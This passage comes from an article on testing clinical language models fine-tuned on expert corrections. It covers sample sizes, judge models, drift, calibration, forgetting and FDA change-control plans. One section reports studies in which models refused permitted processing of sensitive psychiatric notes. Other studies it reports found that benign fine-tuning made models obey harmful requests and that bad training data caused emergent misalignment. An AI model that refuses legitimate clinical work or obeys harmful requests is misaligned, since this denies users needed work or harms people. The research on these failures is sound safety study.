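In the study by Liu and colleagues, learning the first annotator's conventions can explain only some of the model's lead. They reviewed the disagreements between annotators and attributed 49% to human error and 39% to ambiguity in the reports. On breast reports, a common error was overlooking a lymph node mentioned deep in a long report, which is a mistake rather than a difference in convention. GPT-4, which had not trained on any of the labels, also matched the first annotator more often than the second annotator did, by about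 4 points on average. Fine-tuned Llama was another 4 points ahead. That gain could come from better reading, learning the first annotator's conventions, or both. For the bone marrow reports, the first annotator was a hematologist and the second a medical student, so the comparison there also reflects a difference in experience.

Labelling conventions can be hard to notice. The radiologists who labelled the liver reports for Lin and colleagues counted suspicious findings as present but marked "R/O metastasis" as absent, even though doctors often write "R/O" ("rule out") when they suspect something and want to exclude it. A model trained on these labels would learn to treat the phrase as a negative, and another hospital's radiologists might count that as an error.

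In a better test, at least two experts label every report without seeing the model's answer or each other's. A third expert settles disagreements without knowing who gave which answer. At two minutes a label, two readings of 400 reports take about 27 hours, not counting the time to settle disagreements. To compare a person with the model fairly, the team also has to leave that person's labels out of the consensus, so each report needs at least three readers.

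A team that already has two sets of test labels can do an easier check by comparing the model with the annotator whose labels it did not train on. The two annotators of the breast reports gave identical answers on 75.5% of them. If the model matches the second annotator on clearly more than 75.5% of reports, it has learned more than the first annotator's habits. If it matches on clearly fewer, its score against the first annotator overstates its reliability.

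### How many reports a test needs

If a model scores an accuracy of p on n random reports, the 95% margin of error is approximately

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model scores 90% on 100 reports, the 95% margin of error is 5.9 percentage points, so the score is compatible with a true accuracy from about 84% to 96%. Halving the margin takes four times as many reports, so with 400 it is 2.9 points.

A comparison between two models can be more precise if both answer the same reports. Suppose the old model scores 88% on 400 reports and the new one 92%:

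| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 340 | 12 |
| Old model wrong | 28 | 20 |

Only the 40 reports that one model got right and the other got wrong help to decide between them. If the models were equally good, these reports should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 28 to 12 would occur by chance less than 2% of the time (McNemar's test). The 95% interval for the improvement runs from 0.9 to 7.1 points. Treating the scores as coming from two separate sets of reports would widen the interval to −0.1 to 8.1, and the improvement would not be statistically significant. The 12 reports that the new model got wrong and the old one got right are also worth reading, because they show what the training may have damaged.

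These formulas assume that the reports are independent. If the test set includes several reports per patient, the interval will be too narrow unless the team calculates it by repeatedly resampling whole patients.

A team can use a non-inferiority test when it only needs to show that a new model is not meaningfully worse than the old one, for example because the new model is cheaper to run. The team sets a margin in advance, the largest drop in performance it would accept. The new model passes if the confidence interval rules out a larger drop.

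Liu and colleagues calculated their margins from the sizes of their test sets. The margin was 5.9 points for the 218 bone marrow reports, 6.3 for the 294 breast reports, 8.2 for the 130 prostate reports and 13.5 for the 72 kidney reports. The smallest test set therefore had the loosest standard, and a model could pass on kidney reports even if the data were compatible with it being 13 points worse than the second annotator. This made little difference for fine-tuned Llama, which scored higher than the second annotator on all four datasets. But a better margin would be based on how many additional errors would be acceptable for the research or the patients.

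A strict margin requires a large test set. Suppose two models are equally accurate and differ on 10% of reports. A team needs about 2,000 reports to have an 80% chance of showing that the new model is at most 2 percentage points worse. With 400 reports, a margin of about 4.5 points is more realistic.

Reliability is even harder to measure on rare findings. The breast test set had only five reports of adenocarcinoma without a more specific type. If a model found all five, the 95% interval for its recall would run from 48% to 100%. The Emory test set had just five subacute and six chronic bleeds, and finding all six chronic bleeds would raise the lower limit only to 54%. A model that generally misses almost half of such findings could therefore get a perfect score on these few cases by luck.

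The kidney test set had the opposite problem, with only four reports that did not show cancer. A program that always answered "cancer" would be right on 68 of 72 reports, or 94.4%. The second annotator scored 93.1% on this question, and fine-tuned Llama scored 98.6%, which is three more correct reports than that program would get. Four negative reports are too few to estimate how often Llama would report a cancer that is not there.

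To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 95%, a model has to find about 60 positive cases without missing any. If a finding occurs in 1% of reports, a random sample would need about 6,000 reports to include 60 positive cases. It is more practical to add a separate set of positive cases and use it only to measure recall. The team should find these cases in several ways, such as diagnosis codes, cancer registries and searches for different phrases. If the team finds them with the model under test, the set will leave out the cases that the model misses. The team still has to measure precision on the random sample, or have an expert check a random sample of the model's positive answers.

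### Scoring summaries and letters

Evaluating free text requires both comparing the draft with a clinician's version and checking whether the record supports each statement. Agreement with the clinician's version can improve while unsupported statements increase, as Jeong and colleagues found with unfiltered edits. If support from the record were the only check, a summary with one true but trivial sentence would pass.

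*DocLens* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measures both how well a draft matches a clinician's reference text and how well the input supports it. A language model splits the draft and the reference into claims that each state one fact. Claim recall is the share of the reference's claims that the draft supports, and claim precision is the share of the draft's claims that the reference supports. The drafting model also has to cite the input for each statement, and citation recall is the share of statements fully supported by their citations. A made-up potassium level could raise claim recall if it happened to match the reference, but it would lower citation recall because nothing in the input supports it.

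Five medical experts compared drafts of visit notes for completeness, with three experts judging each pair. For the physical examination sections, their scores correlated at 0.79 with claim recall and 0.33 with ROUGE-L, which measures overlapping words. In a similar comparison, the correlations were 0.75 for claim recall and 0.14 for MEDCON, the measure of shared medical terms that Jeong and colleagues used. These gaps exaggerate the usual difference because Xie and colleagues showed the experts only pairs of drafts that claim recall and the other measure ranked differently, and the measures usually agreed.

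The choice of judge model also matters. GPT-4 agreed with the experts more closely than the smaller Mistral, which often accepted partial support. For example, Mistral treated "no tenderness" in the abdomen as evidence that there were also no masses.

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) checks a text against the patient's whole record without relying on the drafting model's citations. It splits the text into statements, searches the record for relevant facts, and has a language model mark each statement as supported, not supported or not addressed. In one summary, it flagged the statement that a patient had been intubated because of worsening septic shock, since the nursing notes recorded that the intubation was for a procedure. A comparison with a reference summary would catch this error only if the reference gave the reason for the intubation.

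To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours judging 13,290 statements about 100 patients, with three clinicians per statement. On single-fact claims from AI-written summaries, the clinicians agreed with one another 88.5% of the time, and VeriFact's verdicts matched their consensus up to 92.7% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable, which weakens Chung and colleagues' suggestion that the system checks facts better than the average clinician. Clinicians were compared with other individuals, who each make mistakes, whereas VeriFact was compared with a consensus from which majority voting had removed many of those mistakes.

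Agreement was also much lower, at 34.0%, on the statements that matter most, those that at least one clinician marked as not supported. Part of this drop comes from how the subset was chosen. If one clinician objects to a claim and the other two accept it, only one of the three pairs agrees, which gives 33%. Still, a figure this close to 33% suggests that many objections came from a single clinician. A team that has one person check groundedness will therefore miss some unsupported claims and flag others that colleagues would accept.

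Automatic judges can check far more text than physicians can. The review *Artificial Authority* describes a judge model that took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about 10 minutes for physicians, and its scores agreed strongly with theirs. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, clinicians list the key facts that a discharge summary must contain, and several language models vote on whether each is present. The models' votes agreed with the majority of seven physicians with a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single expert. This method catches omissions but not invented statements, so it also needs a groundedness check.

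A team should test its judge before relying on it, and the judge should not be the model that wrote the training data, because that model may miss the kinds of errors it made there. PhysioNet's *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026) provides the labelled statements from the VeriFact study, which a team can use for a first check. Clinicians then need to score a random sample of the team's own drafts, including some that the judge approved. If the judge scores every draft, the adjustment that Ashouritaklimi and colleagues use for test labels would also apply.

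### Changing the record to see whether the answer changes

A model can get the right answer for the wrong reason, for instance by matching a keyword. In the liver study by Lin and colleagues, a program that only searched for the name of each finding had an F1 of 98% for hemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels. It outscored every language model tested, including GPT-4. A high score on hemangioma therefore shows very little about how well a model reads. For metastasis, the same program scored only 49%, while the best model scored 85%.

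Lin and colleagues also collected the test reports that named a finding the radiologists had marked as absent. NegBio, an older rule-based program, reported cirrhosis when the text read "No imaging evidence of cirrhosis". Their model handled such reports better than GPT-4, although there were few of them.

A team can create similar tests by editing reports from the locked test set. A rewording test changes a report's wording but keeps its meaning, so the answer should stay the same. For example, "no lymph node involvement" might become "nodes negative". If a fine-tuned model does worse on the reworded reports than on the originals, while the base model does equally well on both, fine-tuning has probably made the model rely on particular phrases.

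The team can also reword the instructions. In Murin's study, rewording changed about one answer in eight. If two models differ by only 2 or 3 points with a single prompt, the team should repeat the comparison with several prompts before choosing between them. It should also run the same prompt twice to see how many answers change by chance.

In an evidence-removal test, the team deletes the passage that supports the answer, and the model should then report that the information is missing. The breast pathology task suits this test because Liu and colleagues' prompt tells the model to answer "N/A" if the report does not cover the left breast. If the team deletes everything about the left breast and the model still names a cancer there, it is guessing from the rest of the report. The team has to delete every mention of the diagnosis, which often appears in both the summary and the detailed description,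 because the original answer is still correct if one remains.

Because Woo and colleagues left unanswerable questions out of their training data, their model always gave an answer, even when the report didn't contain one. A test set in which every report contains the answer would not have revealed the problem. Expert corrections carry the same risk if the experts only see reports that contain the requested information.

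The team should score each original report together with its edited version and count the pair as correct only if both answers are right. Suppose a fine-tuned model is right on 184 of 200 original reports (92%), but still gives the old answer on 60 of those 184 after someone removes the evidence. It then passes at most 124 of the 200 pairs, or 62%. If the base model passes more pairs, fine-tuning has raised the score on ordinary reports while making the model more likely to give an answer the record doesn't support.

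## What fine-tuning changes beyond the corrected cases

Training on one hospital's corrections also changes how the model behaves in cases that no expert corrected. The fine-tuned model usually does worse at other hospitals than at the one that supplied the corrections, though still better than before training. Its stated confidence can become too high, it can lose skills outside the task, and it may refuse fewer harmful requests. Each round of training can change these behaviors again, so a hospital needs to retest the model before each release.

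### At another hospital

Fine-tuning on data from one hospital teaches the model how that hospital's clinicians write, as well as the task. Clinicians elsewhere use different abbreviations and templates, so the model may miss findings that it would have caught in familiar wording.

Frydman-Gani, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection*, measured this with 11 open models. They fine-tuned each one on 1,477 notes from a psychiatric hospital in Manizales, Colombia, to list the concepts in a note, such as hopelessness or delusions. They then tested the models there and at a second Colombian hospital. Five of the results, for the 97 concepts common enough to score at both:

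| Model | Macro-F1, first hospital | Macro-F1, second hospital | Recall, first | Recall, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Aya-35B | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Mistral-small (24B) | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

At the second hospital, macro-F1 fell by 0.02 to 0.16 across all 11 models, mostly because recall fell, and larger models lost less. Every model still did better there than it had with only a prompt. The same clinicians labelled both test sets, so different labelling habits are an unlikely cause. But the notes came from partly different sections of the record, which may explain some of the drop.

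Hospitals can't freely share a model trained on patient records because it may reveal text from them. Frydman-Gani and colleagues therefore also trained Mistral-small on synthetic notes built around short phrases that annotators had marked in real notes. They could release this version, which scored 0.81 at the first hospital and 0.73 at the second.

A new type of document has a similar effect. In *Toward Cross-Hospital Deployment of Natural Language Processing Systems*, Shimizu, Nishiyama and colleagues (2025) trained a Japanese version of Llama-3.1 8B to mark disease names in published case reports. Its F1 was 78.4 on other case reports and 69.8 on progress notes that ten physicians wrote for the study. GPT-4o, with one worked example in its prompt, dropped less (53.4 to 49.9) but still scored much lower on both. The score on its own notes matters more to the second hospital than the size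 of the drop.

Sometimes little of the benefit of fine-tuning carries over to a new dataset. *Improving Interactive Diagnostic Ability of a Large Language Model Agent* (2025) describes diagnostic models trained on one hospital dataset and tested on another from a different country. The first diagnosis was right in 38% of cases, compared with 37% for an untuned model. When the datasets were swapped, it was right in 18%, compared with 23%. The paper still concludes that the models generalise well.

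A lower score at a new hospital can also mean that the task is harder there. In *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (2026), a system trained at one hospital had an area under the precision-recall curve (where 1 is perfect) of 0.887 there, 0.884 at a second hospital and 0.816 at a third. Training the system's final classifier on the third hospital's own notes raised the score only to 0.824, so training elsewhere explains very little of the gap. An earlier classifier's score fell further between the first two hospitals, from 0.85 to 0.78, according to *Why Do Self-Harm Prediction Models Struggle to Generalise?* (2026).

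A model can score lower at a new hospital than it did on its original test set. The remedy is to label a random sample at the new hospital and, if the score is too low, add some local corrections. For *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing* (Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues, 2026), clinicians labeled 200 notes from a cancer hospital in Pakistan. Models trained on public, largely American notes had an F1 at least 15% lower on the Pakistani notes than on their own test sets. Training on 80% of the local notes raised F1 by 7.5% to 15%. Most of the models were small BERT-type models, which may need local examples more than larger ones do.

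### In later years

Practice and vocabulary also change within one hospital. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures*, fine-tuned models on 1,064 neck CT reports from 2017 and tested them on 7,503 reports from 2018 to 2022. The models had to identify which vertebrae had a fresh fracture. Fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B averaged an F1 of 0.87 over 90-day windows, compared with 0.67 without fine-tuning. It reached this average although the patients' ages, the fracture rate and the reports' vocabulary had all shifted. All the 2017 reports were used for training, so there is no test score from that year for measuring how much performance fell.

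Hu and colleagues also tried a remedy that takes no extra expert time. During training, the model writes several short summaries of the fracture findings in each report, and the one that best fits the expert's labels becomes a second training target. After training, the model fills in the labels without writing a summary. Training this way raised the average from 0.87 to 0.89 for Gemma-3-4B and from 0.62 to 0.75 for the much smaller Gemma-3-1B.

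A model's performance may decline faster on tasks that depend on current medical knowledge. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that models' accuracy on questions about medical guidelines fell steadily as the guidelines got newer, with no sudden drop at the training cutoff. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that models do best on general text from years close to those they trained on, and do worse on later text than on earlier text. A team that wants to know how its model will do next year should therefore test it on the most recent reports available.

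### When the model is too sure of itself

If a model's confidence is reliable, a hospital can accept its confident answers and send the rest to an expert. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the model is right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures it by sorting answers into groups, or bins, with similar confidence:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

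Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total, and the other two terms are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model answers one question about each of 400 reports:

| Confidence | Reports | Average confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 300 | 0.98 | 285 (95%) |
| 0.9 or below | 100 | 0.80 | 65 (65%) |

The ECE is 0.75 × 0.03 + 0.25 × 0.15, or 0.06. In both bins, the model is less accurate than its confidence implies.

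A risk-coverage curve shows what the hospital gains by deferring to experts. Coverage is the share of answers the hospital accepts, starting with the most confident, and risk is the error rate among those. In the example, accepting only answers with a confidence above 0.9 gives a coverage of 75% and a risk of 5%. Accepting everything raises the risk to 12.5%. The curve depends only on how the answers are ordered by confidence, so a model with a poor ECE can still be good at flagging doubtful cases.

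Fine-tuning can make a model overconfident because the training loss, −ln p, keeps falling as p, the probability the model assigns to the target text, approaches 1. Once the model gets every training example right, it can lower the loss further only by becoming more certain. After several passes through a few hundred corrections, that certainty can carry over to new reports, including those the model gets wrong. Giving ambiguous notes a single label adds to the problem because it trains the model to be certain where clinicians would disagree.

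For the same reason, a team has to reset its thresholds after each round. In the example, suppose another round of training raises the model's confidence in all 100 doubtful answers to above 0.9 without changing the answers. All 400 answers now pass the old threshold of 0.9, and the error rate among accepted answers rises from 5% to 12.5%. If the order of the answers by confidence has stayed the same, a higher threshold would restore the 5% rate. To find that threshold, the team needs labelled reports from outside the training set, because the model's confidence on the training reports is inflated.

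### Letting the model annotate the easy cases

In *RadAnnotate*, Shetty, Goldman and Filkov (2026) used thresholds of this kind to divide annotation between models and experts. They fine-tuned four copies of Qwen2.5-7B to mark terms in chest X-ray reports. One marked anatomy, and the others marked findings that were present, absent or uncertain (such as "possible edema").

They scored the output by counting the terms that the model marked correctly and dividing by that number plus the extra and missed terms. For each copy, they then tried every threshold from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01, on 256 labelled sentences. They kept the lowest threshold that reached a target score, or the best available one if none did. On another 255 sentences, the system accepted a sentence if at least 95% of the terms it had marked passed their thresholds:

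| Target score | Accepted automatically | Score of accepted sentences | Score of sentences sent to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 228 (89%) | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 0.85 | 160 (63%) | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 0.90 | 140 (55%) | 0.92 | 0.77 |

The thresholds separated easier sentences from harder ones. Shetty and colleagues summarise the result as automatic annotation of 55% to 90% of reports at scores of 0.86 to 0.92, but they tested single sentences, and a typical report has four or five. If each sentence had an independent 55% chance of passing, only about 5% of five-sentence reports would pass in full. The real share is probably higher, because difficult sentences tend to occur together. The estimated saving of 55% of expert time has the same problem, because they assume two minutes per sentence but give one to three minutes for a whole report.

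Uncertain findings did not reach even the lowest target. Shetty and colleagues write that they sent every report with such a finding to an expert, but they list a threshold of zero for this category in their results, which would send none of these reports to an expert. The model's confidence was also poorly calibrated on uncertain findings, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.35, compared with 0.07 for findings that were present.

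Isotonic regression can repair some of this by replacing each confidence score with the accuracy observed at similar scores, without reversing their order. It lowered the two ECEs to 0.20 and 0.03. With thresholds set for the 0.80 target, the system then accepted 20% fewer sentences, and the score of those it accepted rose from 0.865 to 0.890. Shetty and colleagues expect that another hospital would have to recalibrate the thresholds.

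A model's calibration can also worsen over time. In *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients*, which did not use a language model, an unchanged model still ranked later patients well, but its probabilities had become too extreme. A hospital that sends cases to an expert only when the model's confidence falls below a threshold therefore also needs an expert to check a random sample of the accepted answers, or high-confidence mistakes will go unnoticed.

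### Skills the model loses

A language model uses the same weights for many tasks. Fine-tuning changes those weights to reduce the loss on the new examples, and that loss does not penalize getting worse at other tasks. The model can therefore lose earlier skills, which is called catastrophic forgetting. LoRA limits how much the weights change but does not prevent forgetting, and the collapsed online DPO runs described earlier show how severe it can be.

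Fine-tuning can lower the score for individual concepts even when it raises the average. In the Colombian study, it lowered the average F1 for electroconvulsive therapy by 0.3, although every mention in the test set used an abbreviation that also appeared in the training data. This may be partly because the task changed. Before fine-tuning, the models answered a separate yes-or-no question about each concept, but afterwards they had to list all the concepts in a note together, which makes it easier to leave one out.

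The format of the training examples also matters. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) looked for recommendations in current American cancer guidelines that the small model Qwen3-4B rejected. They recorded the model's outdated alternative and how it differed from the recommendation, much as a correction pairs a draft with an expert's version. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to turn this material into four kinds of exam question, all based on the same 2,530 patient cases. In one kind, extended matching, several related cases share one list of possible answers, so the model has to tell similar cases apart.

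Huang and colleagues tested cancer staging, which was the target of the update, and also used HealthBench Professional, a broader test based on clinicians' real conversations with AI. They included two knowledge-editing methods, which change a model's stored facts more directly:

| Training | Staging accuracy | Broader medical score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 0.247 |
| Extended matching | 64.8% | 0.263 |
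| Short answer | 62.7% | 0.253 |
| Multiple selection | 61.7% | 0.243 |
| Fill in the blank | 61.5% | 0.237 |
| Knowledge editing (RECIPE) | 63.8% | 0.099 |
| Knowledge editing (AlphaEdit) | 57.9% | 0.087 |

RECIPE came second on staging but lost 60% of the broader score. None of the four question formats did serious damage, and extended matching did best on both tests. Huang and colleagues link its success to smaller changes in the model's internal activations. That can't fully explain it, because short answers changed the activations most but still preserved the broader score better than multiple selection or filling in blanks did. A team could try extended matching by putting several similar reports and one list of labels in each training example, though Huang and colleagues did not test it on extracting data from records.

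An outdated test can make successful training look like forgetting. In an older set of lung cancer questions, only 43.8% still agreed with current guidelines. Every updated model scored below the original on this set, and extended matching fell from 32.7% to 23.2%. On liver cancer questions from the same test, 92.2% of which were still current, extended matching rose from 63.1% to 82.1%. A hospital that keeps its test reports for years needs to check whether the labels still follow current rules.

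How much forgetting matters depends on what else the model does. If it only fills in a pathology table, the loss of other skills may do no harm. If it also drafts letters, the hospital can switch off the LoRA adapter to use the base model for that work, or mix older examples into the training data, as described earlier. Either way, the hospital should test the model on its other tasks before and after each training round.

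### Weaker refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and further training on harmless data can make the models less likely to refuse them. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model obeyed rose by at least 10 percentage points.

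The type of training data strongly affected how often models obeyed harmful requests after fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B originally obeyed 0.7% of them. After LoRA training on 1,600 examples of general instructions or coding requests, it obeyed 34% to 59%. After training on maths problems or medical exam questions, it obeyed no more than 1.4%. Medical exam questions changed the rate by only a few percentage points in any model, but maths problems raised it by 23 to 35 points in one other model. Repeating the same training with a different random seed could change the result by up to 26 points, so one safe round does not guarantee that the next will be safe.

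Cao and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the original models' activations and applied them to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of a request, the classifiers still separated harmful from harmless requests in every fine-tuned version. At the last token before the answer, the separation shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in models with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. Training seems to have changed how the models begin an answer without removing the information that a request is harmful. A separate filter could in principle use that information to block the request.

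These results suggest that training on short labels is less risky than training on letters and replies to patients, which look more like general instruction data. This is an inference, because Cao and colleagues used no clinical records. Medical training does not reliably make models safer. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall safety benefit from it. One family of medical models was consistently safer than the general models it came from, while three others were less safe.

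In experiments, models trained on deliberately bad medical advice went on to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. This is a reason to take wrong corrections seriously, but the training answers in those experiments were consistently harmful, whereas an expert's mistakes are usually a small minority and don't all push the model the same way. A wrong 0 in a table is also very different from dangerous advice to a patient. A closer parallel would be a software error that swapped the preferred and rejected replies in a DPO dataset, because the model would then be trained to prefer the worse reply in every pair. Reading a random sample of the finished training pairs would catch this error.

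Safety tests should include both harmful requests and legitimate clinical text that sounds alarming. In the Colombian study, untuned models occasionally refused to process notes with very sensitive psychiatric content, and the scoring counted each refusal as "not present". A hospital can reduce the risk further by giving staff a form with fixed questions instead of an open chat window.

### When to stop, and what to watch afterwards

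Later corrections usually improve the model less than early ones. In the neck CT study, standard fine-tuning of Gemma-3-4B gave a macro-F1 of 0.74 with 20 reports, 0.80 with 100 and 0.89 with 1,064. The first 80 additional reports raised the score by about 0.06, and the next 964 raised it by about 0.09. Those 964 would take 32 hours at two minutes a report.

A team can stop collecting corrections when the gain on development reports no longer justifies the experts' time, provided that rare findings have stopped improving too. It should also read the remaining errors. Hu and colleagues found that nine of 30 missed fractures came from reports with ambiguous wording, and more examples might not fix those errors. But 13 came from reports that described the fracture explicitly, where more corrections could still help.

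The team then runs the full set of tests on the version it plans to release. These tests cover accuracy on locked reports, calibration, performance on other tasks, and refusals.

After release, some warning signs can be tracked without expert labels, such as a change in report length, new vocabulary, or a rise in the share of cases that fall below the confidence threshold. A change in how often the model reports a finding is harder to interpret, because the patients may have changed rather than the model. To find out which changed, an expert has to label a fresh random sample at regular intervals.

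Poor results in a single quarter are weak evidence of drift. The neck CT test set had only 71 fractures of the third vertebra in five years, or three to four in each 90-day window, so missing one more would lower recall by at least 25 points. Even without fine-tuning, Gemma-3-27B's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.05 across windows. A team can pool several periods for rare findings and run the old and new versions of the model on the same reports.

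### What regulators ask of a model that changes

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. These rules usually don't cover a model that only fills a research database, but they may cover one that helps diagnose or treat patients. A significant change to a device normally requires a new application, which would be impractical after every round of corrections.

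A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get certain changes to a device approved in advance. In its final guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA says a plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device, under any of its three main routes to market. Changes the plan covers then need no further application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application.

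For a correction loop, the plan might allow retraining on new reports from the same departments with the same list of labels. It would set out how experts label the reports, which tests each version must pass, and when the manufacturer returns to the previous version. Using the same model to recommend treatment would be a new purpose, so the manufacturer would probably need a new application.

The rules for generative AI medical devices are still unsettled. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper and asked for comments on how to assess these devices before release and monitor them afterwards. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the FDA proposes to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The FDA received more than 500 comments with competing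 advice, according to *GenAI*, a news report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS).

Other regulators are moving towards similar plans. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* covers a document from an international forum of device regulators on how national agencies could adopt them. Hospitals that build their own models may eventually get separate rules. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed that Congress create a framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. Gottlieb opposes both regulating these models as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.
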